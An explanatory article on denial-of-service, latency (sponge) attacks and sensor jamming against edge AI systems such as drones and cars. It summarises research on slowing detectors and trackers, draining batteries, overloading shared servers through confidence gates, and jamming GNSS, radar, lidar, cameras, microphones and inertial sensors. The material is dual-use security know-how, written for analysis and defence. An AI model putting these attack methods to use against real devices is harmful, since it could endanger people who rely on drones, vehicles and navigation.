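# Sensor jamming and denial-of-service attacks on edge AI systems

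## What is edge AI, and how can it be denied service?

Edge AI means running AI models on the device that collects the data, or on a computer close by, rather than in a distant data centre. Phones, cars, drones, security cameras, wearables and industrial sensors all do this to some degree. Local processing gives faster answers, saves bandwidth and keeps private recordings local. A device that needs no connection can also keep working without one. However, the model has to fit within the device's computing power, memory, energy and radio capacity.

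Denial of service is any attack that stops a system from answering, or from answering in time. Edge devices can be flooded with traffic, as websites are, but they also rely on sensor and radio signals that somebody nearby can drown out, and often on a battery that extra work drains. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025), which proposes stacking a safety chip on the edge processor, states that tight limits on resources and bandwidth give such attacks "a more debilitating impact" at the edge. Whether that holds depends on how a device uses its time and energy in normal operation.

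### One frame, from camera to rotor

A drone searching open country for a missing person, for example, carries a camera, a satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver that uses systems such as GPS, a small computer, a battery, and a radio link to a ground server shared with other drones. The onboard computer runs a small object detector, a model that draws boxes around the people and obstacles in each picture. A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next, and the flight software steers the drone. The server runs a larger and more accurate detector. Some commercial drones have similar hardware. Skydio lists an NVIDIA Jetson Orin processor, positioning by both GNSS and camera, and at most 40 minutes of flight for its X10.

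At 30 frames a second, the camera has 33 milliseconds (ms) to expose and read out each picture. A full-HD colour picture has 1920 × 1080 pixels at three bytes each, or 6.2 megabytes, so the raw video comes to nearly 190 megabytes a second. The computer's memory handles that rate easily, but a drone's radio generally can't.

Next the computer shrinks the picture to the size the detector expects, runs the model, and turns the raw output into a list of boxes. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) timed these steps on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a palm-sized board with a graphics processor (GPU), using YOLO26s, a small detector trained to find fruit. The whole sequence took 13 to 15 ms, of which the model took about 6.2 ms, so more than half the time went on the other steps. The board drew about 12 watts while running, using roughly 0.17 joules per image, and 6.1 watts when idle. These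 figures are for a well-tuned system. Before the team converted the model with NVIDIA's optimising software, the same sequence took 37 to 38 ms.

*LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) cites 20 frames per second as the usual minimum for real-time drone operation below 30 km/h. That allows 50 ms per frame, during which a drone flying at 30 km/h travels about 42 cm. If the flight software needs each result within 50 ms (the deadline), a detector that finishes in 15 ms leaves 35 ms of slack.

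The tracker can't use all of that slack, because it shares a board with the flight software. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) tested a much heavier model that works out a drone's position from camera images. The model ran at 5.5 updates a second alone on a Jetson Orin NX, and at 4.7 with the flight controller on the same board. Image size and memory set further limits. *SDG-Track* (2025) ran a family of detectors on a Jetson Orin Nano, whose processors share 8 gigabytes of memory. Going from a 640 × 640 picture to the full 1920 × 1080 slowed one small detector from about 100 frames a second to 15.5, which is too slow for the 50 ms deadline, and the largest detector ran out of memory.

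The last step is to act on the result or send data over the radio. Ten bounding boxes, each with four coordinates, a class and a score, fit in a few hundred bytes. Video is much larger and can take longer to send than to process. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) streamed a drone's 720p video over Wi-Fi to a nearby computer. The video took 80 to 120 ms to arrive and 22 to 35 ms to process, and the drone moved about 150 ms after the camera saw the gesture. The link also took most of the time in a small wireless car. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports that a typical frame took about 27 ms to reach the host computer, while the neural network that drives the car took 2 to 2.5 ms. Some delays were much longer, and the total from camera to motor reached 308 ms.

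The radio can also use most of a device's energy. Lee, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used in each step of handling one picture on a battery-powered camera node in *Is Low Power Enough?*. The node's radio used LoRa, a slow, long-range standard for small sensors.

| Step | Time (ms) | Energy (millijoules) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capture the picture | 214 | 130 |
| Write it to a memory card | 292 | 73 |
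| Run the detector | 446 | 160 |
| Send a cropped piece by LoRa | 1,844 | 692 |

The radio uses about 65% of the total energy, even though the node discards most of the image before transmitting. Processing the image for one second and sending a two-kilobyte result takes 1.7 seconds in total, while sending the raw 5-megabyte image would take half an hour. Energy is the scarce resource for a sensor that has to last a year on AA cells, whereas a drone is mostly short of time, because its motors use far more energy than its computer or radio.

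### How big the computers are

"Edge" covers a wide range of hardware. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes microcontrollers that run AI as having a few hundred kilobytes to a megabyte of memory and clock speeds of 120 to 216 megahertz, two to three orders of magnitude below phones and single-board computers. The most capable microcontrollers have since improved. According to its specification, STMicroelectronics' *STM32N647A0*, from the same family as the chip in the camera node, runs at 800 megahertz and has 4.2 megabytes of on-chip memory, and versions with the AI accelerator perform 600 billion operations a second.

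The drone's board belongs to the next class up, for which NVIDIA publishes a table of specifications. For the data centre, NVIDIA publishes figures for its current Rubin GPU and a plan for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of them. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power used by everything else on the site.

| Hardware | Peak operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
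|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STM32N6 microcontroller | 0.6 trillion | 4.2 MB on chip | not listed | about 0.4 W, whole board in use |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 67 trillion | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin developer kit | 275 trillion | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W |
| Rubin GPU | 50,000 trillion | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s | about 2,500 W, with its share of the site |

The first column overstates the advantage of the larger machines. Rubin's figure is for 4-bit numbers, which are easier to multiply than the 8-bit numbers common on smaller boards. It is also a "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the multiplications. NVIDIA notes that the Orin Nano Super's 67 trillion is sparse too. Measured gaps on a small model are narrower. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, a desktop graphics card ran YOLO26s in about 1 ms, roughly six times as fast as the Jetson.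 The gaps widen again among smaller devices. Lee and colleagues found that one compact detector took 94 ms on the STM32N6 and 14.4 seconds on an older style of low-power microcontroller without an accelerator.

A bigger onboard computer can run more models, but it drains the battery faster. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) tried to run the full set of models for a mobile robot with an arm. The models didn't fit on a Jetson Orin with 32 gigabytes of memory. They did fit on larger boards such as the Jetson Thor, but those boards drained the robots' batteries up to 160% faster.

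### What counts as denial of service

Security engineers sort attacks by what they damage. An attack on confidentiality lets an outsider learn something, such as what the drone's camera sees. An attack on integrity makes the answer wrong, as when the detector labels the missing person a bush. An attack on availability delays the answer or prevents it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that takes this division from the US standards institute NIST, notes that most research on attacking AI models has dealt with integrity. It places lateness under availability because a car that perceives a pedestrian one second late may as well not have perceived the pedestrian.

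Jamming is deliberate interference that stops a sensor or radio receiver from recovering the signal it needs. A jammed GNSS receiver on the drone gives a poor position or none. Spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, so the drone gets a plausible but wrong position. Spoofing is primarily an integrity attack, but it matters here because a spoofed drone may well stop doing its job, and because a defence that copes with a missing signal can fail against a false one.

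In a network flooding attack, the attacker sends more requests or data than a shared link or server can handle, so legitimate traffic has to wait or gets lost. Operators have long used defenses against this, such as limiting how many requests each sender may make.

A latency attack, also called a sponge attack, gets past such limits because it doesn't depend on volume. It uses an input or a tampered model to make inference (the running of the model) take more time or energy. Gu and colleagues liken it to attacks on ordinary software in which a short, carefully chosen text makes a search routine run for an extremely long time. The usual measure is the amplification factor, which is the time or energy used under attack divided by the amount used in comparable normal processing. If the drone's detector normally takes 15 ms to process a frame and takes 45 ms on an altered frame of the same size,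 the factor is 3. The detector may still draw correct boxes around real people, in which case a monitor that checks only accuracy will miss the attack.

### Where the drone can lose service

These attacks target the sensor, the link, the processor or the shared server. Kurshan and colleagues instead divide edge systems into application, network and device layers, and put jamming in the device layer. That division is too coarse here because jamming GNSS and jamming the radio link cause quite different problems for the drone.

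Interference at the sensor can keep the picture or position from reaching the computer, and a faster computer doesn't help if that data never arrives. Disruption on the link can stop a drone from sending video or receiving an answer, even when its sensors and processor work. Extra work at the processor delays the detector and anything else that shares the board, and it drains the battery. A drone that nobody has attacked can still lose service from the server, because other machines use it too. Pohland and colleagues found that both inference times and network delays rose when several robots competed for the same computer.

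How much each place matters depends on where the model runs. With local inference, the whole model runs on the drone, so a jammed radio link does not stop it from analyzing images, though it still needs its sensor and processor. With offloading, the drone sends the picture to the server and waits for the result. This gives it access to a larger model but makes it dependent on the link and the server. Pohland and colleagues found that even a few tens of milliseconds of extra latency lowered a robot arm's accuracy by more than 10%.

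Split inference runs the model's first layers on the device and the rest on a server. What crosses the link is then the intermediate output of some layer *l*, which is worth sending if it is smaller than the picture. Bakhtiarnia, Milošević and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Split Computing for Efficient Deep Edge Intelligence*, write the total time as

*T* = *T*(device) + *D* · *c* / *r* + *T*(server)

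where *D* is the size of the original input, *c* the size of the intermediate output as a fraction of it, and *r* the data rate of the link. Full offloading is the case with no device time and *c* = 1, and for local inference only the first term is left. The formula leaves out the return of the answer and any queue at the server, both of which an attacker can lengthen. Because the best place to split changes with *r*, their method moves the split as the link gets better or worse, and drops the server altogether when the link is too slow.

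A rough calculation for the drone shows how much the benefit of offloading depends on *r*. The detector's 640 × 640 input is 1.2 megabytes uncompressed. Suppose the server processes it in 2.5 ms, about what the desktop card took. To beat the onboard computer's 15 ms, the image must cross the link in less than 12.5 ms, which requires nearly 100 megabytes a second. Compression greatly reduces that rate, but it takes time and, according to NVIDIA's specification, uses one or two of the Orin Nano's six processor cores for 1080p video. Offloading therefore has little benefit for a detector this small, and the main reason to use it is to run models that the drone can't run at all.

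That is why many designs use a confidence gate, a rule that accepts the small model's answer if it is confident and otherwise offloads the input. In *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (2025), the small model gives every picture a class and a confidence score, and the score determines whether the picture goes on to the server. This works because accuracy usually rises with confidence. The gate saves time and energy on average, as long as most pictures are easy. The worst case takes longer because a doubtful input has to go through both models, as *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (2026) points out for a similar pair. With the Wi-Fi and server times measured for the gesture-controlled drone, a doubtful frame would take roughly 117 to 170 ms, two to three times the 50 ms deadline. The drone can therefore use the server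 to decide whether a shape in the grass is a person, but it has to avoid trees without the server.

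## Why can the same attack harm an edge device more than a data centre?

Kurshan and colleagues apply their claim to false sensor inputs, denial of service, sensor jamming and poisoned data, but they mention it only in passing in their introduction and never measure it. They did not attack an edge system or a cloud system to compare the harm. The paper's only figures concern the wiring and cost of the proposed safety chip, which would add between 3.75% and nearly 60% to hardware costs, depending on the price of the original system.

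The stated reason, limited resources and bandwidth, also applies to some of these attacks more than others. A faster computer can't restore a jammed camera's picture; it can only help the device try to manage without the camera. "Limited resources" covers several separate disadvantages, and some edge devices have only one or two of them.

### What an edge device may lack

A designer who wants to save weight, money and power has good reason to choose the smallest board that keeps up with the camera. Such a board has little time for extra work. Many edge devices also run on batteries, so extra work makes them shut down sooner, whereas in a data centre it raises the electricity bill.

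A drone also can't add a processor in flight. Cloud services can scale automatically, assigning more computing power as their workload grows, and *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (2025) lists this among the cloud's advantages. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, lists reduced scalability among the drawbacks of edge devices.

Edge devices also have less capacity to run security software. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that microcontrollers are too small for much of the protection that ordinary computers use, including TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. This argument is weaker for newer chips such as the STM32N6. A Jetson can run a security monitor, but doing so leaves the detector less time to meet its deadline.

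Edge devices vary a lot in what backup sensors they have. Kurshan and colleagues assume that edge systems have redundant sensors, and their design switches between them during an attack. That assumption is reasonable for a car, and partly true of the search drone if it can work out its position from either GNSS or its camera. A cheap camera node may have only one camera and no backup.

People can also get close to edge devices. Huckelberry and colleagues rated eleven attacks on very small AI devices on a standard severity scale, mostly assuming that the attacker has physical access. They rated three as able to seriously damage availability: overwriting the memory, causing hardware faults and tampering with a model update. None of the eleven is jamming, flooding or a latency attack, so the ratings can't show whether those are worse at the edge. A sensor's exposure depends on where it is, rather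 than on where the model runs. If the drone's detector ran in a data centre, somebody on the ground could still interfere with the camera.

### How much extra time a deadline allows

Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of spare time. Suppose that a system normally takes time *T* to process a frame, and that one stage, such as the tracker, takes a fraction *f* of that time. This fraction is the stage's critical-path share. If an attack makes the stage *A* times slower and leaves everything else alone, the new total is

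(1 − *f*) · *T* + *A* · *f* · *T* = *T* · [1 + *f*(*A* − 1)]

The system misses its deadline *D* only if this total is greater than *D*, which means

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

Put in milliseconds, the attack has to add more time than the slack, *D* − *T*.

Suppose the deadline is the camera's 33 ms per frame and the tracker normally takes a tenth of the total processing time, *T*. If *T* is 20 ms, the tracker takes 2 ms and the slack is 13 ms, so an attack must make the tracker take more than 7.5 times as long to cause a missed deadline. If *T* is 30 ms, the tracker takes 3 ms and the slack is also 3 ms, so the attack only has to more than double the tracker's time. An attack that makes the tracker take five times as long would raise the faster system's total to 28 ms, which still meets the deadline, and the slower system's to 42 ms, which misses it.

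The table adds three more cases, again with an attack on a stage that takes a tenth of the normal time.

| System | Normal time (ms) | Deadline (ms) | Slack (ms) | Stage must become slower by more than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Camera system with time to spare | 20 | 33 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Camera system near its limit | 30 | 33 | 3 | 2 times |
| Search drone, tuned detector | 15 | 50 | 35 | 24 times |
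| Search drone, before tuning | 38 | 50 | 12 | 4.2 times |
| Large detector in the cloud | 215 | 250 | 35 | 2.6 times |

The drone's two rows show that ordinary performance tuning is also a defence. A security monitor has the opposite effect because it takes up processing time. If a monitor added 2 ms to the camera system near its limit, only 1 ms of slack would remain, and an attack could use that up by slowing the tracker by little more than a third.

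The cloud example uses measurements from Schafhalter and colleagues, quoted in *Denial of Deadline* (Tavori, Sela and colleagues, 2026). A large detector took 859 ms on a Jetson Orin and 147 ms on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and a typical round trip over 5G took another 68 ms. Tavori and colleagues use a deadline of 250 ms for driving. The Jetson misses it, while the cloud takes 215 ms in total, leaving 35 ms of slack, as much as the drone has. But a 10% slowdown would add 21.5 ms to the cloud's total, so a slightly larger one would miss the deadline. A powerful server doesn't guarantee a wide margin, because its operator may use the extra power to run a larger model.

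The formula assumes that stages run one after another. If two run at the same time, slowing the shorter one may not increase the total delay. The formula also treats each frame separately, although a system that falls behind on one frame may start the next one late.

### What happens to the battery

The same calculation applies to energy. If inference uses 30% of a device's power and an attack makes inference use four times as much, total consumption rises to 1 + 0.3 × (4 − 1) = 1.9 times normal. The battery then lasts about 53% as long (1/1.9). The fourfold figure is based on a study of sensing devices, cited by Gu and colleagues, in which an attack that tampered with the model's training raised energy use to about four times normal. Pruning, which removes less useful parts of a model, reduced that to about 1.3 times, at which the battery in this example would last 92% as long.

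Other devices lose much less. In the LoRa camera node described earlier, the detector accounts for about 15% of the energy used per picture, so a fourfold rise in the detector's energy use would cut battery life to 69% of normal, ignoring what the node uses while asleep. If the drone's motors and other parts draw 200 watts, an attack that raised its computer's power draw from the usual 12 watts to the 25-watt maximum would shorten a 40-minute flight by just over two minutes.

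Every extra joule that an attack makes a device use shortens its battery life, whereas a slower tracker does no harm until the system misses a deadline. The device may catch up on delayed frames once the attack ends, but it can't recover the charge it used.

### When a slower model becomes a failed system

Most published studies of latency attacks report how much the attacked model or stage slowed down. Gu and colleagues argue that you can't tell from the slowdown alone whether the surrounding system will fail, and they set out six conditions that determine whether it does.

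1. The slowed stage must take up enough of the total time. One attack gave a detector about 188 times as many candidate boxes to sort through, but the whole process took only 2.7 times as long.
2. The attack must use up the slack before it reaches a ceiling. Many detectors limit how many boxes they produce, and language services limit the length of an answer. *TrackFlood* (2026) used altered images to slow the tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin. Small changes to the pixels caused no missed deadlines at 33 ms, while changes four times as strong could make the system miss every one.
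3. Existing limits can change the kind of failure. A timeout prevents a long delay but leaves the system without an answer. In one test on a chain of several models, the defences left a choice between a collapse in throughput and throwing away 96.7% of the data.
4. Extra work can build up over time. A tracker remembers objects for a while after losing sight of them, so false ones accumulate. SlowTrack, an attack on car cameras, raised the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to almost 1,700.
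5. Sharing spreads the harm. If several users depend on one processor, an attack through one of them can delay all the others.
6. The outcome depends on what the system does with a late result. SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of simulated runs. A car that stopped safely whenever its results came late would lose service without crashing.

The sixth condition is the best reason to worry about edge devices in particular. A two-second delay is a nuisance in a chatbot but may cause a collision in a car. However, the danger comes from controlling something that moves, so a data centre that steers robots remotely has the same problem.

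### The same attack on different processors

No published study appears to have tested the same attack on both a complete edge device and a complete cloud service. The closest are two studies that ran the same attacks on several processors.

In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues projected patterns of light onto roads, buildings and vehicles in front of a self-driving test car. The patterns make the detector report large numbers of objects that aren't there, which slows the removal of duplicate boxes and object tracking. The team recorded the car's camera footage during 34 of these attacks and replayed it on two older Jetson boards and three desktop graphics cards.

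| Processor | Normal time (ms) | Average under attack (ms) | Times slower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jetson Nano | 130 | 7,170 | 55 |
| Jetson TX2 | 110 | 3,200 | 29 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 62 | 1,790 | 29 |
| RTX 3070 | 35 | 175 | 5 |
| RTX 3080 | 13 | 175 | 13 |

The ratios are approximate because the normal times come from a different collection of driving videos, but the difference in delay is still very large. A drone flying at 30 km/h would travel 60 metres while waiting for the Jetson Nano, compared with 1.5 metres for the RTX 3080.

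The slowdown ratios don't follow the same pattern. The RTX 2080 Ti, a large desktop card, and the Jetson TX2 both became 29 times slower. Muller and colleagues think the ratio depends more on how efficiently a processor uses its memory than on its raw speed. They take 100 ms as the limit for safe driving. On average, all five processors exceeded this limit under attack, and both Jetsons exceeded it even without an attack.

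*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three attacks on two Jetson boards, a desktop card and an A100, a data-centre processor, in a cloud shared with other customers. Under the two strongest attacks, even the A100 took longer than 33 ms per frame. The Jetsons spent most of the extra time comparing detection boxes, while the larger cards spent it moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor. Customers of a shared cloud machine compete for that data transfer, and the attacks were more effective on the A100 than on the desktop card, which had only one user. The test covered only the detector, not the network, and it doesn't show whether a cloud operator could have helped by adding machines.

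*Latency NMS Attacks* disputes that this type of attack matters much in practice. It retested published attacks on the duplicate-removal step and found that the delays stayed within what later stages of the system could tolerate. According to Gu and colleagues, the retest covered seven hardware platforms and allowed 100 to 500 ms, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed 33 ms. A detector that takes 80 ms under attack would therefore pass the retest's standard but fail Wang and colleagues'. Gu and colleagues also point out that the retest based its conclusion about hardware on timing artificial sets of boxes on each platform, not on running every attack on every platform. The retest didn't include the projector attack.

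These measurements support part of Kurshan and colleagues' claim, that the same attack can cause a much longer delay on a weak processor. They don't show that edge processors always slow down by a larger multiple, or that data-centre processors are safe.

### Where the data centre does worse

Local inference keeps working when a radio link is jammed. Kurshan and colleagues use this to argue for their design, a safety chip on the device that can keep running when the network fails. Limited bandwidth therefore harms an edge device only to the extent that the device depends on the network, while a service that runs entirely in the cloud needs the network for every answer.

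An attacker also has less room to slow down a small model that does a fixed amount of work. *TrackFlood* tested newer detectors that always process the same number of possible boxes, and their running time under attack stayed within 1% of normal. Only the tracker that used their output slowed down. Language models are much easier to slow because, unlike simple object detectors, they write their answers piece by piece, and an attacker may be able to make the answer longer. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that raised the response time of a cloud translation service from 1 ms to 6 seconds. Phones that run small language models may have the same weakness.

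A shared server also lets one attacker affect many people. *GateDrain* (2026) describes an attack on confidence gates that makes the small model unsure more often, so the device offloads more inputs. Gu and colleagues report that this increased demand on the server by a factor of only 2.16. But the server was already close to capacity, and the 99th-percentile completion time for other users' requests increased by a factor of between 2.3 and 12.8.

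Tavori and colleagues simulated a similar problem for cars. Each car runs a small detector on every frame and sends some frames to a larger model in the cloud. If the cloud's answer takes longer than 250 ms, the car ignores it and uses its own. In the simulation, the cloud completed 99% of normal requests within 92 ms before the attack. About 4,000 extra requests, sent in short bursts, raised that time to 2 seconds. Automatic scaling responded too late because new machines take time to start.

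The small detectors in the cars kept answering on time throughout the attack, so an operator who checked only for late answers would have seen nothing wrong. But tracking quality fell by an average of 7 points on a 100-point scale, to about what the small detector achieves alone. The loss ranged from 2 to 18.7 points depending on which part of the video the attack hit, and accuracy on some rare objects, including stop signs, fell by nearly half.

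## What happens to an AI system when its sensors are jammed?

Jamming a sensor doesn't usually slow the processor. The search drone's detector takes about as long to process a frame full of glare as a clear one, so it still meets its 50 ms deadline, but its list of bounding boxes may be wrong or empty. The harm depends on what the sensor outputs during the interference and what the model does with that output.

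### Why satellite navigation is the easiest to lose

GNSS satellites are more than 20,000 km away, and a receiver can't increase their transmission power. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to drones, reports that the power reaching the antenna can be as low as 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A usable Wi-Fi signal is roughly a million times stronger.

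The signal is even weaker than the radio noise that comes from the warmth of the receiver and its surroundings. The power of this thermal noise is

*N* = *k* · *T* · *B*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *B* the bandwidth. At room temperature, in the 2-megahertz band of the basic civilian GPS signal, *N* is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, or 80 times the power of the signal. The receiver can still find the signal because each satellite repeats a known code. It multiplies the incoming signal by its own copy of the code and averages the result, so that the satellite's signal adds up while the noise mostly cancels out. Averaging for one millisecond cuts the noise by a factor of about 2,000, which leaves the signal 25 times as strong as the noise.

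Jamming adds interference, *I*, to that noise. The usual measure of what remains is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio:

SINR = *S* / (*I* + *N*)

Without jamming, the ratio in this example is 25. If the interference that survives the averaging is four times as strong as the noise, the ratio falls to 5, and if it is 24 times as strong, the ratio falls to 1. A jammer can do this easily because it is so much closer than the satellites. Received radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a transmitter 1 km from the drone arrives 400 million times as strong as the signal from a satellite 20,000 km away that transmits at the same power.

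Zeng and colleagues describe how the failure spreads through the receiver. Very strong interference exceeds the range of the input stage, which clips the signal. Weaker interference makes the match with the satellite's code harder to tell from noise, so the receiver finds satellites more slowly or not at all. If it has already locked on to satellites, its distance measurements become less steady, and it may lose the lock. A receiver normally needs four satellites to work out its position and the time. As it loses them, its position estimate goes from slightly noisy to poor, and eventually it can't produce one.

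Many high-precision drones get their position to within centimetres by using corrections from a ground base station. If somebody jams the base station's GNSS receiver, the corrections can stop, even for a drone outside the jammed area. Some drones also compare the signals at two GNSS antennas to work out which way they are facing, and jamming makes this heading estimate much less accurate.

None of this affects the search drone's camera, so the detector can still find the missing person. But the drone calculates the person's location from its own, so if its position is 100 metres off, the rescue team will go to a place 100 metres from the person.

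### Tests on jammed receivers

Laboratory tests often feed artificial satellite signals and interference to a receiver by cable, which keeps the conditions constant and avoids disturbing anyone else. *JaGNet* (2025) shows results from one such experiment, which repeated the same 100 seconds of jamming 50 times. The receiver's location and the arrangement of the satellites stayed the same, but the position it calculated drifted differently each time. A single test therefore can't show how far off a jammed receiver will be.

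Jamming doesn't always stop a receiver from giving a position. Zeng and colleagues cite a test in which an older receiver, the u-blox 5H, gave a valid position 16% of the time at one level of strong jamming and 14% at a higher one. Software that reacts only to a complete loss of signal would also have to handle these occasional positions.

In *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025), a smartphone lost every satellite signal about 10 metres from a simulated jammer. The weakening of the jammer's signal with distance was also simulated, so the 10-metre figure applies only to that set-up. When the jamming stopped, the phone locked on to false satellite signals instead of the real ones. A position that returns after an interruption therefore needs checking before a drone relies on it.

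The main open-air tests take place each year at Jammertest, on the Norwegian island of Andøya. *Low-Complexity Direct Geolocation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers from Low Earth Orbit* (2026) calls it the largest exercise of its kind. The organisers know the location and power of every transmitter, whereas researchers who study illegal or military jamming generally don't. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that jamming at the 2024 event substantially reduced the accuracy of an affordable receiver that used two frequency bands.

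The 2024 event also disturbed services that might seem to be independent backups. According to *Guardian Positioning System*, the interference affected the timing of mobile phone base stations and the shared databases that phones use to estimate their location from nearby networks. Location errors from such services were mostly within 200 metres in normal conditions but mostly 600 to 700 metres under attack, so a phone that switched from GNSS to network positioning would still have got a location, but a much less accurate one than usual.

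### GNSS interference outside the tests

The best statistics come from aviation, because pilots report interference and aircraft broadcast their positions. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, says reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher. Some of that increase may come from better reporting.

Many incidents are never recorded. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport, according to an Aviation Week article summarised in the RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The true number may be 50 times higher, according to the same article, which would be about 300,000.

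Tracking data also gives a much higher figure than the reports do. In CNN's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt quotes Benoit Figuet, founder of the tracking company SkAI Data Services, who estimates about 900 affected flights a day in 2026. That is nearly 330,000 a year, or just under 1% of the 38.7 million flights that IATA counted in 2025. The figure covers interference in general, so it doesn't confirm the estimate for spoofing. The Wall Street Journal (2024) used the same company's data to report more than 1,100 affected flights a day in August 2024, but that article was about spoofing, so the two figures don't show a decline.

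Airliners usually cope with GNSS interference because they have other navigation equipment and trained pilots, and Figuet calls the risk manageable. But the interference can affect several aircraft systems at once, because they use the same GNSS receiver. Hunt describes clocks showing the wrong time and pilots getting ground-proximity warnings to pull up when they were already at a safe altitude.

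Losing GPS can contribute to a crash when other things go wrong too. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny, Russia, where fog made it difficult to land using radio beacons. The plane turned back after two failed attempts, later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 people. Russia's president has said that Russian air-defence missiles exploded near the plane. Figuet says that GPS interference wasn't the primary cause but prevented the plane from landing where it should have.

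In the second crash, on May 14, 2026, an air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico at night, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS as part of an exercise at White Sands Missile Range. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that the pilots had been warned to expect the jamming. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the pilots told air traffic control that they had lost GPS, and a supervisor asked the military to stop. Five minutes before the crash, the supervisor told the military it could resume. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin based on the investigators' preliminary report, says the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation.

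These figures don't measure how often drones lose GNSS. They probably understate the problem for drones, since Hunt notes that drones and missiles are usually the intended targets and airliners are affected by accident. A small drone also has less backup equipment than an airliner and no pilot on board to notice that the map is wrong.

### How interference affects the other sensors

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. The waves spread out on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the power of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Interference travels only one way, so it weakens more slowly. If it raises the background noise to 16 times its normal level, the radar can detect a given object only half as far away, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Pedestrians reflect less than cars, so they disappear first. Interference that resembles the radar's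 own signal can also make the radar detect objects that aren't there.

Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure distance and build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A filter blocks most light at other wavelengths, but outside light at the laser's wavelength still reaches the detector. This light can add false points and, if it is strong enough, blind the detector and leave a gap in the cloud. A gap is particularly hard for the AI model to interpret because open space in front of the car may also return no reflections.

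In an ordinary 8-bit camera image, each pixel's brightness has a maximum value of 255. Once a bright light has pushed part of the picture to that maximum, software can't recover the details there. Reflections inside the lens can spread the glare, and automatic exposure may then darken everything else. The projected patterns in Muller and colleagues' tests don't damage the picture this way, because the camera records them clearly.

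Ultrasonic sensors, common in parking systems, use echoes of high-pitched sound to measure distances of up to a few metres. Loud sound at the same pitch can hide the echo. Depending on its software, the sensor may then report an error, or it may report a maximum distance or no obstacle at all, neither of which indicates a fault to the car.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, usually by detecting how tiny weights on springs move inside a chip. Sound or vibration at the right frequency can shake the weights, and an electromagnetic pulse can create false voltages in the wiring. The sensor then registers movement that didn't happen. This is particularly dangerous for a drone because its flight controller uses these readings many times a second to stay level.

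In *TinyML meets IoBT against Sensor Hacking*, a 2024 workshop paper, Singh and Mishra tested electromagnetic pulses on two small boards with motion sensors. The pulses were meant to change the readings without damaging the sensors. One sensor was connected by wires, and the other was built into a board that ran a neural network to tell whether wind or an intruder was moving a border fence. The network was right 95.4% of the time in normal conditions, though it mistook 6.9% of intrusions for wind. It would receive false readings in the same form as real ones, and these could set off an alarm or hide an intruder.

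Noise can cover the words a microphone is recording, and very loud sound exceeds the microphone's range and distorts the recording. Sound too high for people to hear can also interfere, because a microphone's output isn't exactly proportional to its input, and this may turn some of the sound into audible noise in the recording. A speech recogniser may then return nothing, or words that nobody said.

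Most of these attacks require the attacker to be closer or to aim more precisely than GNSS jamming does. A light has to reach the camera's lens, and ultrasound fades quickly in air. A GNSS jammer can affect every receiver over a wide area, even if its operator doesn't know where the drone is.

### When a model loses one of its sensors

Many driving systems combine cameras with lidar, partly so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. Researchers test whether this works by deleting or altering one sensor's data in recorded drives. Most use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They score the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

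*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors after removing all lidar points or replacing all camera images with black ones.

| Detector | mAP with both sensors | Without lidar | Without cameras |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 |
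| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |

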